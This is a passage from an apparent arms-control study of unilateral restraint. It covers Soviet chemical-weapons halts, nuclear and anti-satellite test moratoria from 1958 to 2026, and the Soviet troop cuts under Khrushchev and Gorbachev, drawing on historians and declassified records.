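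The Soviet Union also began to accept the inspections it had long resisted. In 1987 it agreed that a country should have no right to refuse an inspection that another demanded. The American draft treaty had proposed this, and many analysts had assumed that the United States had included it because Moscow would never agree, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1987). At the end of December the Soviet government announced that its stock did not exceed 50,000 tons and hinted that it might build binary weapons if the Americans continued, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Disclose Size of Chemical Arms Stockpile*.

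For the next two and a half years the United States was the country openly producing chemical weapons. In September 1989 President Bush offered to destroy more than 80 per cent of the American stock before any worldwide treaty if the Soviet Union did the same. UNIDIR points out that American law already required the country to destroy about that much. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, replied that both sides should also stop producing chemical weapons, including binary ones, as his country had done. The United States refused. Ten days after Shevardnadze's speech, by Fedorov's account, the Soviet leadership issued a secret decree ordering more research on binary weapons. Gorbachev's halt may well have ended mass production, but development continued until January 1993.

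The United States and the Soviet Union agreed at a summit in Washington in June 1990 to stop producing chemical weapons at once. Each would also cut its arsenal by about 80 per cent, with inspectors from the other side watching the destruction. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary, prepared to end all three binary weapons programmes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. Only the artillery shell had reached production. The Bigeye bomb, which had technical problems, was still awaiting tests, and a rocket warhead was in research.

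The agreement never formally came into force, but by then the worldwide treaty was close. Governments had been working towards it for two decades. The Biological Weapons Convention had committed its members to keep negotiating a chemical ban, and the American and Soviet governments held their own talks from 1976 to 1980. States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in Paris in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. It bans production and possession and, unlike the biological treaty, has inspectors. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban* reports that its members have since destroyed all the stocks they declared. The United States finished destroying its stocks in 2023.

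### What moved Moscow

American restraint did not slow Soviet production, at least in the first decade of the halt. While the United States was making no chemical weapons, the Soviet Union began making its version of VX, developed Novichok and funded a large modernisation programme. The halt may have helped the talks of the 1970s. These had produced broad agreement by 1979 on what a treaty should cover, but they broke off in 1980 as relations worsened. Still, this was a poor test of whether restraint works. The United States never formally declared its halt, kept tens of thousands of tons of agent and announced a new generation of weapons after four years. A Soviet planner could reasonably have concluded that the Americans were only waiting for better weapons. A Soviet government text of 1984, republished by the Marxists Internet Archive, called the binary programme "chemical rearmament".

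Soviet negotiators began making concessions before Congress funded the binary programme in 1985. They accepted regular inspections of the destruction of stocks in 1982, and in February 1984 they agreed that inspectors could be present continuously. Congress was still refusing to fund production then, but Reagan had been asking for the weapons throughout, so his plans might have had some influence. The case for the programme is that Gorbachev announced a halt and accepted inspections within two years of the funding. Yet when production began, the Soviet government said that it would not change its approach to the negotiations, and UNIDIR concluded in 1990 that the programme had had "only a limited effect" on the multilateral talks. The programme did give the United States something to stop in return in 1990, but by then the Soviet Union had already announced its own halt.

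Gorbachev's wider change of policy explains the timing better. In 1987 he was making concessions on several kinds of weapons. Documents in the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) show that he gave up new missiles to meet American demands, and proposed deep cuts in conventional forces and talks on eliminating chemical weapons. People involved in the chemical talks gave narrower reasons. Kuntsevich said the Soviet Union had stopped production because other governments complained that its secrecy was holding up a treaty. Richard Butler, the Australian ambassador to the talks, thought the Soviet arsenal was becoming obsolete. Kuntsevich is an unreliable source, given what he was hiding, but Butler's view fits the CIA's estimate that the Soviet Union needed little new agent by then.

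There is less evidence that money drove the decision. Halting production of a few hundred tons a year would have saved little, and the Pentagon estimated that destroying the American stockpile would cost $2.7 billion.

None of this evidence records Soviet leaders discussing why they should stop. According to the Online Archive of California's *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers*, the papers of Kataev, a Soviet arms control official, include extensive material on eliminating chemical weapons. They may show how much the American programme worried Soviet leaders. Until historians establish that, the most likely explanation is that Gorbachev wanted agreements with the West and did not need to make more of a weapon his army already had in bulk. The binary programme may have hastened his decision, but the evidence that it caused the decision is weak.

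## Unilateral halts to nuclear and anti-satellite testing

A halt to nuclear testing is much easier to check than a halt to making nerve agent, because a nuclear explosion shakes the ground or scatters radioactive debris. Governments have announced testing halts many times since 1958. Some rivals joined within months, and others went on testing.

### What a halt costs

Engineers test a nuclear weapon to learn whether a new design works, how large its yield (explosive force) is, and whether an accident could set it off. A state that stops testing mainly gives up new designs, since it keeps its bombs and can go on building the designs it has already proved. In August 1986, Gorbachev argued for a halt by citing the "simple logic" that nobody can upgrade nuclear weapons without tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*.

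How much a state loses by halting tests depends on timing. Laboratories usually test in series and then spend months studying the results, so a state that has just finished a series loses little by pausing, while a rival about to begin one loses the data it was counting on. The loss also depends on how much a state already knows. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests when it stopped in 1992, and China 45 when it stopped in 1996. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, found specialists agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would too and could catch up. A halt that all sides observe therefore tends to preserve the leading state's advantage.

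A state that wants to cheat can still try to hide a small test. In an ordinary underground test, the bomb sits in close contact with the rock, so much of the shock wave reaches distant seismometers. The National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA (2026), explains that a state can muffle this signal by exploding the bomb inside a large underground chamber, a method called decoupling. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 American scientific study which found that decoupling in a salt cavity had once made a test look 70 times smaller. In hard rock the factor would be only 20 to 40, so an explosion equal to 400 tons of TNT would look like one of 10 to 20 tons.

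The international monitoring network can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more anywhere. Near known test sites, where it has records of past explosions for comparison, it may detect explosions of a few tons or less. A state could hardly hide a test the size of the Hiroshima bomb, which had a yield of about 15,000 tons, but it might hide a very small one. According to the 2012 study, tests below 100 tons are useful for safety work and for developing simple low-yield weapons, and somewhat larger ones can help improve more advanced designs.

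### The halts of 1958 and the Soviet resumption

American officials were arguing about a halt to nuclear testing in the early 1950s. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing so the United States would stay ahead. President Dwight Eisenhower saw the diplomatic case for stopping. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told the National Security Council in May 1954, as quoted by the National Security Archive. But he was reluctant to overrule the commission.

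On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union became the first nuclear power to announce that it would stop nuclear testing, and it called on the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just completed a series of tests, and the United States was about to begin 35 in the Pacific. The United States went ahead, Britain also tested, and the Soviet Union resumed testing at the end of September.

By then a second attempt was under way. In August Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped testing. The suspension would begin on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. Soviet and Western scientists had agreed over the summer that a network of monitoring posts could detect all but fairly small explosions. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped. The United States had conducted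 77 tests that year and the Soviet Union 34, so both had plenty of data to study.

The parallel halts lasted almost three years without a signed agreement. Talks stalled over inspections, which the Soviet Union opposed because it feared spies would discover that it had exaggerated its nuclear strength, according to Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023). Project Syndicate's *Nuclear Lessons Unlearned* describes how weapons establishments pushed hard to resume testing. In August 1959 the Soviet government pledged not to test unless a Western power did. At the end of that year Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice. France, which had made no pledge, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, and Soviet officials later used the French tests to justify their own.

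The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961, Washington time, that it would resume nuclear testing. It began on 1 September and carried out more than 50 explosions in just over two months. One of them, on 30 October, had a yield of about 50 million tons of TNT and remains the largest nuclear explosion in history.

The Soviet Union could not have organised such a series in a few weeks. American intelligence agencies concluded on 7 September that Soviet leaders had probably made the decision in late July, but that preparations at the test sites had been under way "for many months", according to the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate* (1961). The analysts thought the most urgent technical reason for testing was work on missile defences, and that Western firmness over Berlin had determined the timing. In the fuller text, the State Department's *Special National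 Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), they noted that the Soviet Union had shown little interest in negotiating a test ban since early spring, and left open whether it had also tested in secret during the halt. American scientists at Los Alamos carried out secret experiments in those years, with nuclear yields equivalent to less than a pound of TNT.

The United States had prepared less than the Soviet Union to resume testing. Papers published online by the human rights group ICAAD show that staff in Nevada were not told to prepare underground tests until 1 September. They fired the first on 15 September. President John F. Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had resumed "without warning but after a great deal of preparation", in a report reprinted by Realtime1960s, a website of news from the period. Large atmospheric tests took longer to organise, and the American series in the Pacific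 did not begin until April 1962. Because it had observed the halt without preparing for its end, the United States lost perhaps eight months of atmospheric testing. It made up for much of the lost testing with 96 tests in 1962, but the sense of having been tricked lasted for decades.

### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. He also announced that American, British and Soviet negotiators would soon meet in Moscow. They agreed on a text by 25 July, and the three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. The treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground.

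Kennedy's pledge probably raised the chance of a Soviet halt only a little, although it looks like a clear success. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had already frightened both leaders, and fallout from the tests had alarmed the public in many countries. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had accepted the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke. In the inequality set out earlier, p0 was therefore already high.

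The treaty also required much less than the halt of 1958. Both countries had recently finished large series of atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union carried out 79 tests of all kinds in 1962. They could move later tests underground. The negotiators could drop the dispute over inspections because each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory. Both states conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

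### Gorbachev's halt, 1985 to 1987

By 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union had signed treaties limiting underground explosions to the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT, but the US Senate had not approved them. Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* that the main treaty was "mired in arguments over Soviet cheating".

On 10 June 1985, three months after taking office, Gorbachev wrote to President Reagan to propose a joint halt to nuclear testing. He wrote again on 28 July to say that the Soviet Union would stop testing on its own from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. He announced the decision publicly on 29 July. Bidgood and Revill have used memoirs and declassified papers to reconstruct why the Americans refused to join.

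Many of Reagan's officials remembered the Soviet Union's return to testing in 1961, and Jack Matlock, later ambassador in Moscow, recalled that they were determined "never to be taken in again" by a halt without verification. The timing of Gorbachev's halt also counted against it. The United States had begun modernising its nuclear forces in 1981, with a revived bomber, a new land-based missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines, while the Soviet Union's own modernisation had slowed. Some American officials also believed that the Soviets had carried out an unusual number of tests just before stopping. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests; they don't have any more to do".

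Missile defence made a halt even less attractive. Reagan had already decided not to trade away the Strategic Defense Initiative, his programme to shoot down missiles, and some officials suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct it. Their suspicion had some basis. A Soviet paper prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit discussed how limits on testing could hold back American work on beam weapons, one of which was to draw its power from a nuclear explosion.

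The public announcement, a day after the private letter, convinced some in Washington that the offer was a "grandstand call". Matlock thought Soviet leaders behaved this way when they expected no agreement. But the Americans were also trying to win over the public. After Gorbachev's letter arrived, they quickly invited Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, and announced the invitation just before he went public. The Soviet news agency TASS called the invitation a distraction.

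A more tactful Soviet approach would probably not have changed the American answer. Reagan concluded in December 1985 that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security, which ruled out a halt on any timetable. The same month, Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the Soviet Union if the United States also stopped testing. Time reported that Reagan responded with a "conciliatory" letter suggesting that experts meet to discuss verification. He still refused to stop testing, so the lack of inspections was a real objection but did not decide the American answer.

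Within weeks of the halt, Time's *Disarming Tiff* described an "unexpected public relations advantage" for Moscow. American government analysts, in a paper held by the Reagan Library (1986), judged that Gorbachev had aimed a later extension of the halt mainly at Reagan's West European and American critics. In April 1986, Gorbachev answered the charge that his disarmament proposals were propaganda by asking visiting congressmen why not "catch Gorbachev at his word", according to the National Security Archive.

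In a secret paper of December 1986, Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986), a group that included the defence minister, advised the Central Committee on how to end the Soviet halt to nuclear testing. In the Wilson Center's (1986) translation, they wrote that the halt had been of "great importance" despite the American refusal to join it. They proposed announcing that Soviet tests would resume after the first American test of 1987, which let Moscow blame Washington. The United States tested in early February, and the Soviet Union followed later that month.

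Practical gains came more slowly. Experts from the two countries met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987, and full negotiations on testing began that winter. After visiting each other's test sites in January 1988, the two sides held the Joint Verification Experiment that August and September. Each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site, partly by lowering a cable into the ground near the bomb and timing how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. That speed indicates the explosion's yield, so the method gave them a direct check on the yield limit they had been arguing about.

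Gorbachev's halt was only partly responsible for this, because Reagan had proposed exchanging visits to test sites in September 1984, six months before Gorbachev took power. Bidgood and Revill cite several scholars who think that Gorbachev's persistence gradually weakened Western distrust. That is plausible, but the large concessions he had made on missiles by 1988 must have done more.

### From the Soviet halt of 1991 to the test-ban treaty

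Gorbachev announced another halt, for one year, on 5 October 1991, as part of his response to Bush's withdrawal of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union gave up little by halting, because it had not tested since October 1990 and Kazakhstan had closed the main test site, at Semipalatinsk, in August 1991. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia took over the promise and extended it.

This time other countries also stopped testing. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress passed a law, against Bush's wishes, that halted American testing for nine months. The law allowed a small number of tests after the halt but banned all testing after September 1996 unless another country tested. The last American test took place on 23 September 1992. The law also stopped Britain's tests, which were carried out in Nevada. President Bill Clinton extended the halt in July 1993 and never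 carried out the tests the law allowed. The Soviet halt very likely helped the law's supporters in Congress, who could hardly have won the votes if Moscow had still been testing.

China did not join the halt. It exploded a bomb in October 1993 despite foreign appeals, and kept testing about twice a year until July 1996. Clinton had warned that the United States might resume testing if another country tested, but it did not. The United States had so much more experience that it lost little by waiting. France broke its own halt in June 1995, when President Jacques Chirac announced a final series of tests to check a new warhead and collect data for computer simulations. After six tests and worldwide protests, he ended the series in January 1996 and closed the Pacific test site.

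The United Nations General Assembly endorsed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small, but allows subcritical experiments, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. It has not taken effect because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so. The holdouts include the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and China. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), 179 states have ratified it. Until the treaty takes effect, its members cannot order inspections, and the major powers refrain from testing largely by choice.

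### India, Pakistan and the present dispute

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and each then declared its own halt. Both halts have held, though neither country has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Since then, only North Korea has openly carried out nuclear test explosions, most recently in 2017 (VOV World, *Putin orders proposals on possible Russian nuclear test*, 2025). India's halt means forgoing a test that some of its scientists argue it needs because its hydrogen bomb fell short in 1998. But a test would endanger the civilian nuclear trade that other governments opened to India in 2008. In an essay annexed to Bidgood and Revill's study, Rabia Akhtar draws on the two countries' experience to argue that a unilateral step can be worth taking even if it never leads to an agreement, because it gains time and makes a rival more predictable.

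The American and Russian halts are less secure. On 29 October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Four days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would involve "non-critical explosions" and no nuclear blast (Arms Control Association, *Trump Says U.S. Will Resume Nuclear Testing*, 2025). Wright's department, not the Pentagon, would conduct any nuclear test (CISAC, *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*).

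At a security council meeting on 5 November, President Vladimir Putin's defence minister urged him to begin preparing at once for tests on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Putin tells officials to submit plans for resuming nuclear tests* (2025). CSIS's *Russia’s Latest Nuclear Saber-Rattling* stresses that Putin asked only for proposals on possible first steps. Putin repeated that Russia would test only if the United States did so first. In 2023 he had withdrawn Russia's ratification of the treaty to put Russia on a par with the United States.

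The American government says its rivals have already broken their halts. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that "on an equal basis" referred to secret Russian and Chinese tests (DiNanno, 2026). He accused China of using decoupling to hide a test on 22 June 2020. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for American testing.

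Outside evidence has not settled the matter. Liang reports that the international network recorded two tiny tremors 12 seconds apart that day, but the head of the organisation that runs it said they were too small for anyone to identify the cause from those data. Liang also reports that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found a signal from the region that could fit either an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

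By September 2026 the Trump administration had taken no active steps that year towards an explosive test, though Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association believed it was still studying its options. In November Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said Russia wanted states to observe their halts strictly but would respond if the United States or others tested, according to Kashevarova (2026), in *Ульянов*. Each country has therefore tied its halt to the others' conduct, but they disagree about what that conduct has been. The risk is greatest with very small tests because, although they teach a state relatively little, an accusation that nobody can disprove could give a rival grounds to resume large tests.

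Governments could reduce that risk without waiting for the treaty. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the NNSA, suggested that the United States, Russia and China let one another bring radiation detectors to their subcritical experiments. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is now pressing China for mutual visits to nuclear sites.

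### The anti-satellite pledge

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own dead satellites with a missile, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter. The United States, China and India had all destroyed satellites in earlier tests, and China's, in 2007, left even more debris. On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer destroy satellites in tests of missiles launched from Earth.

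Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Australia and France made the same pledge within the year, and the total later passed 30 states. In December 2022 the General Assembly endorsed the pledge by 155 votes to 9, with Russia and China voting against and India abstaining. Of the four countries that had destroyed a satellite, only the United States has made the pledge. Most of the others had no anti-satellite weapon to test, so their pledges removed little danger, though they helped establish a norm.

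Russia and China object that the pledge covers only testing. The United States can keep its interceptors, one of which hit a satellite in 2008, and can practise without destroying anything. Russia and China want a treaty that bans placing weapons in space and using force against satellites. The United States has rejected their draft because it would not restrict ground-based missiles and includes no means of verification. Each side's proposal fits its own interests. The American armed forces depend heavily on satellites and benefit greatly from orbits free of debris, while Russia and China probably value the ability to threaten those satellites.

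The pledge still makes sense for the United States even if Russia and China don't join, because its own tests would endanger its spacecraft. Sarah Erickson, another contributor to Bidgood and Revill's study, reports that 54 companies in 17 countries have endorsed the pledge and that Italy proposed in 2025 that states consider making it legally binding. She sees a weakness in the campaign because the General Assembly has endorsed the American pledge in only one resolution, while Russia has put forward its own initiative on weapons in space every year since 2014.

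### Why some halts found partners

Most of the halts that rivals matched came when neither side had much to lose by stopping. In November 1958 and in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had each just finished heavy testing, and in 1991 both were completing their modernisation programmes. The United States did not match the Soviet halts of March 1958 and 1985, which came at a convenient time for the Soviet Union but a bad one for the United States. Bidgood and Revill therefore advise states that want a response to act when both sides' programmes are at similar stages.

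France and China both gave up nuclear testing in 1996 only after completing the work they wanted to do, so they may well have stopped regardless of what their rivals did. The American halt of 1992 is better evidence that one state's restraint can prompt another's, because Congress imposed it against the president's wishes after Moscow had stopped testing.

How easily a halt could be verified had less effect on whether other states joined it than on what happened afterwards. The United States kept testing even though it could see that the Soviet Union had stopped under Gorbachev, while the halts of late 1958 began without any agreed inspections. In 1963, verification allowed the two countries to turn restraint in atmospheric testing into a treaty. The difficulty of detecting very low-yield tests now threatens the halt to underground testing.

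A matched halt also may not last. The one that began in 1958 ended after less than three years, when Soviet commanders wanted new weapons and Khrushchev wanted to look strong over Berlin. The current American and Russian halts have lasted more than ten times as long. One likely reason is that their laboratories learned to maintain warheads with computer models and subcritical experiments, so their governments could trust their weapons without nuclear tests.

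## Soviet troop cuts under Khrushchev and Gorbachev

Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev, who both halted nuclear tests, also cut the Soviet army without waiting for Western countries to cut theirs. Between 1955 and 1960, Khrushchev announced reductions of more than three million men and got almost nothing in return. Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 in December 1988, and within two years NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed a treaty limiting tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear weapons in Europe.

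### What Khrushchev announced and what he cut

In the mid-1950s American commanders believed that only nuclear weapons kept the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. They thought it had 175 divisions ready to fight and could ready another 125 within a month. The Soviet government announced cuts of 640,000 men in August 1955, 1.2 million in May 1956 and 300,000 in January 1958. By Khrushchev's count, which the Swedish colonel Nils Lund reported in 1960, these cuts came to more than a third of the 5.8 million men under arms in 1955. On 14 January 1960 Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that the country would cut another 1.2 million men, including 250,000 officers, leaving about 2.4 million.

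The political scientist Matthew Evangelista studied these reductions in *Why Keep Such an Army?* (1997) and in a later book that used declassified Soviet papers. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021), a study of how American leaders read Soviet gestures, reports his figures. The army's authorised strength in 1955 was 4.8 million, almost a million below the public figure from which Khrushchev measured his cuts. The cuts were still real, as authorised strength fell by about a million, from 5.4 million when Stalin died in 1953 to 4.4 million by January 1956, while the Soviet Union announced a cut of only 640,000. If 3.6 million remained at the start of 1960, as Khrushchev's announcement implies, the army had shrunk by 1.8 million since Stalin's death.

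### Khrushchev's reasons

Khrushchev made his case for the last cut in a note to the party leadership on 8 December 1959. He argued that missiles could now destroy any country that attacked, so keeping a huge army as well was "irrational". A cut would free money for the economy and weaken Western politicians who used the size of the Soviet army to frighten their voters. Khrushchev (1959) added that it would do no harm if the other side did not follow, because large armies would drain the capitalist economies. In terms of the inequality set out earlier, he expected the savings and the prestige to outweigh the lost security whatever the rival did.

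Khrushchev also hedged by allowing up to two years for the cut, so the leadership could watch events before completing it, and by suggesting that part-time militia divisions replace some regular units. These divisions would keep their weapons in depots and could fly to Germany within days.

The Soviet Union had few missiles to support this plan. Craig and Radchenko (2018), in *MAD, not Marx*, count about a dozen intercontinental missiles in early 1960, and Bowen counts four. The Soviet General Staff thought it would take 300 to destroy the United States. Khrushchev thought he needed fewer, because he had come home from meeting President Eisenhower in 1959 convinced that Eisenhower would consider even one nuclear explosion in an American city too many.

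Historians and American officials of the time disagree about how far economic need drove the cuts. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, believed in 1956 that the Soviet Union could not afford its army and needed the men in factories and on farms. Evangelista accepts that the cuts were partly meant to relieve a labor shortage, especially on collective farms. But he finds that the shortage was not bad enough to force them, and that the leadership had politically safer ways to find workers. Evangelista's account better fits the note in which Khrushchev treats the savings as an opportunity.

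### The American response

In 1956 American officials doubted that the cut meant much. The Soviet Union had never published detailed figures for its forces, so nobody in Washington could tell a new reduction from an old one. Eisenhower thought the Soviets were merely copying his own policy of relying on nuclear weapons and keeping fewer troops. Dulles later called manpower "the most meaningless thing to talk about", because trained men could go home and quickly return to their units when needed. Khrushchev's militia plan gives Dulles's argument some support. In November 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary, which made it harder to see the cut as a sign of peaceful intentions.

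Ignorance is a weaker explanation for the American reaction in 1960. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, largely accepted Khrushchev's figures and described his motives accurately. He noted that the cuts would leave Soviet forces smaller than the 2.5 million troops an adviser had just recommended as the minimum for the United States. Weeks earlier, officials had argued that cutting American forces without a Soviet proposal would make European allies doubt the American commitment. Khrushchev had now gone further than a proposal, yet they hardly discussed a matching step and turned instead to Soviet missiles and the lack of inspections.

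### Opposition and suspension

Khrushchev's generals accepted the early cuts, partly because Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the popular defence minister, supported them. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov in 1957. Bowen describes serious discontent over the 1960 cut, which threatened the careers of 250,000 officers, and says that Khrushchev strengthened the party's political officers to keep the army loyal. Craig and Radchenko report that the military chiefs all backed the plan when the party leadership discussed it on 14 December 1959. These accounts can both be true, since Khrushchev had appointed many of those chiefs and they had good reason to keep their objections to themselves.

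Khrushchev suspended the troop cuts on 8 July 1961, saying that a Western build-up over Berlin had "compelled" him, according to Real Time 1960s' *Tough talk from Khrushchev*. Tensions had risen since May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane and a summit in Paris collapsed. Khrushchev had started the Berlin dispute himself, and in June 1961 he renewed his demand that Western troops leave West Berlin. The suspension is therefore weak evidence that the West had taken advantage of the cuts.

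### Gorbachev's speech of 1988

By 1988 Gorbachev had signed a treaty with the United States eliminating both countries' intermediate-range missiles and had begun withdrawing troops from Afghanistan. Critics in the West argued that fewer nuclear missiles would leave Europe more exposed to the Soviet army. In the summer of 1988 Soviet officials still saw a cut of 500,000 men as part of a mutual reduction, according to the National Security Archive. By the end of October Gorbachev and a few advisers had decided to cut troops unilaterally.

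Many in the military and the leadership objected, including Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff. *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction* (Gelman, 1989), a RAND Corporation study, describes a struggle over how far to cut the budget, how many troops to bring home and how much more than NATO to give up. Bowen says Gorbachev won his colleagues' consent by explaining the general plan without giving the numbers.

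On 7 December 1988, in his *Speech to the United Nations*, Gorbachev (1988) said the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 within two years. He promised to disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and to withdraw units trained for airborne assault and for crossing rivers under fire. Soviet forces in those three countries would shrink by 50,000 men and 5,000 tanks. The cuts between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains would be 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft.

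The tank withdrawals mattered more than the headline cut of 500,000 men, which was only about 15 per cent of the forces that American analysts counted. An army that hopes to win before its opponent can mobilise needs armour close to the border and engineers who can get it across rivers. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), an American government assessment, calculated that Soviet forces in Eastern Europe would lose half their tanks. This would make it much harder for them to attack at short notice, and they would need far longer to prepare a sustained offensive. Even a large number of extra infantry vehicles could not fully replace the lost tanks.

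### Checking the withdrawal

The Soviet military said that foreign observers and journalists could watch the troops leave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). American intelligence also tracked the equipment, and by September 1989, not quite halfway through the two years, it believed that up to 2,800 tanks and three of the six divisions had left Eastern Europe, about half of what Gorbachev had promised there. Across the wider area, the Soviet Union had removed only about 16 per cent of the promised tanks.

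The analysts also found that Soviet spokesmen had promised more than the army was doing. Officials had said that the six divisions would leave with all their equipment, but most of the artillery and troop carriers stayed behind to strengthen the remaining divisions. Officials had also said that the tanks from Eastern Europe would be destroyed, but many were replacing older ones inside the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* had asked whether the tanks would simply move to the rear.

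The spokesmen's extra claims made a largely honest withdrawal look suspect, but the council still concluded that the cut was real and very significant. It said that most of what the Soviets were doing made military sense and was what it would have expected without those claims.

### From the speech to the treaty

Gorbachev was pleased with the effect. He told the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, that the cut had answered critics who complained that "not a single tank is withdrawn, not a single cannon" (National Security Archive, 1988). The British government called the cut an "important and welcome first step", but pointed out that it would reduce the Warsaw Pact's lead in tanks and artillery only from about 3:1 to 2.5:1 (Hansard, 1988).

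NATO did not match the cut. Within two days of the speech, it proposed limiting the two alliances to about 40,000 tanks combined, close to half the existing number. NATO had only 16,424, so the Soviet side would have to make most of the reductions. Officials said the plan would require the Soviet Union to remove twice as many tanks from Eastern Europe as Gorbachev had offered (Stars and Stripes, 1988).

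Talks opened in Vienna in March 1989, and the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Urals, the total NATO had proposed. In the text printed in *Gorbachev ends the cold war*, Gorbachev called his cuts "unconnected" with the preparations for these talks, but American intelligence believed that he wanted them to lead to a treaty. The cuts probably helped by showing that Moscow would accept unequal reductions. They did not start the process, because NATO had almost certainly begun drafting its proposal before he announced them. The treaty lasted longer than Khrushchev's cuts, but Russia suspended its participation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

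### Why the results differed

Gorbachev's cuts were easier to see than Khrushchev's early ones, but that cannot explain the American response in 1960, when officials believed the Soviet figures. Over the following year they saw the Soviet army shrink from 175 divisions to about 140, at least half of them below full strength, and still offered nothing in return.

Khrushchev's 1958 cut included 41,000 men from East Germany and 17,000 from Hungary, slightly more than Gorbachev withdrew from Eastern Europe 30 years later, so the troops' location does not by itself explain the difference either. The American government suspected that Moscow was taking credit for removing troops it had sent in during the unrest of 1956. Gorbachev gave up the armour for a surprise attack, whereas Khrushchev cut men while boasting of the missiles that would replace them. Americans could therefore believe Khrushchev's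 cuts were real and still feel less safe.

Bowen argues that leaders believe a rival's gesture when they can see that he is risking his position at home. This fits his three cases fairly well. American officials thought the 1956 cut helped Khrushchev politically, and dismissed it. They recognised that Khrushchev was defying his generals in 1960, and that Gorbachev was doing the same in 1988. But believing the gesture did not make them trust the Soviet Union. In 1988 they worried that Gorbachev had taken so great a risk that hardliners might overthrow him and reverse his policies.

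Bowen disagrees with scholars such as Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser, who treat the UN speech as a turning point because, they argue, an aggressive state would not have given up so much. Bowen finds that the new president, George H. W. Bush, began to revise his view of Soviet intentions only when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989. The Berlin Wall had already fallen by then, so it is hard to say how much either the speech or the meeting changed his mind.

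Western politics had shifted less in Moscow's favour between 1956 and 1989 than the outcome suggests. In 1956 Dulles suspected Khrushchev wanted to discourage West Germany from rearming. In 1989 some of Bush's officials thought Gorbachev was trying to separate West Germany from the United States, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, which has published the council's assessment online.

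The Soviet Union was also under economic pressure both times, but American officials drew opposite conclusions from it. Dulles thought that a cut forced by poverty proved nothing about Soviet intentions. In 1989 the intelligence council thought Gorbachev's need to save money gave him a reason to keep his word. Scholars still disagree about how much that need drove him. Some, including William Wohlforth, stress Soviet economic weakness. Evangelista argues that the pressure was again too weak to force unilateral cuts, and gives more weight to Gorbachev himself and to the civilian experts who wanted a defensive army.

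Gorbachev's cuts probably reassured the West more than Khrushchev's because of both the kind of forces he gave up and the rest of his conduct. During the years Khrushchev was cutting troops, he threatened Britain and France over Suez in November 1956 and issued an ultimatum over Berlin in November 1958. Gorbachev made his cuts after signing a missile treaty and while withdrawing from Afghanistan, but American leaders still wanted more proof.

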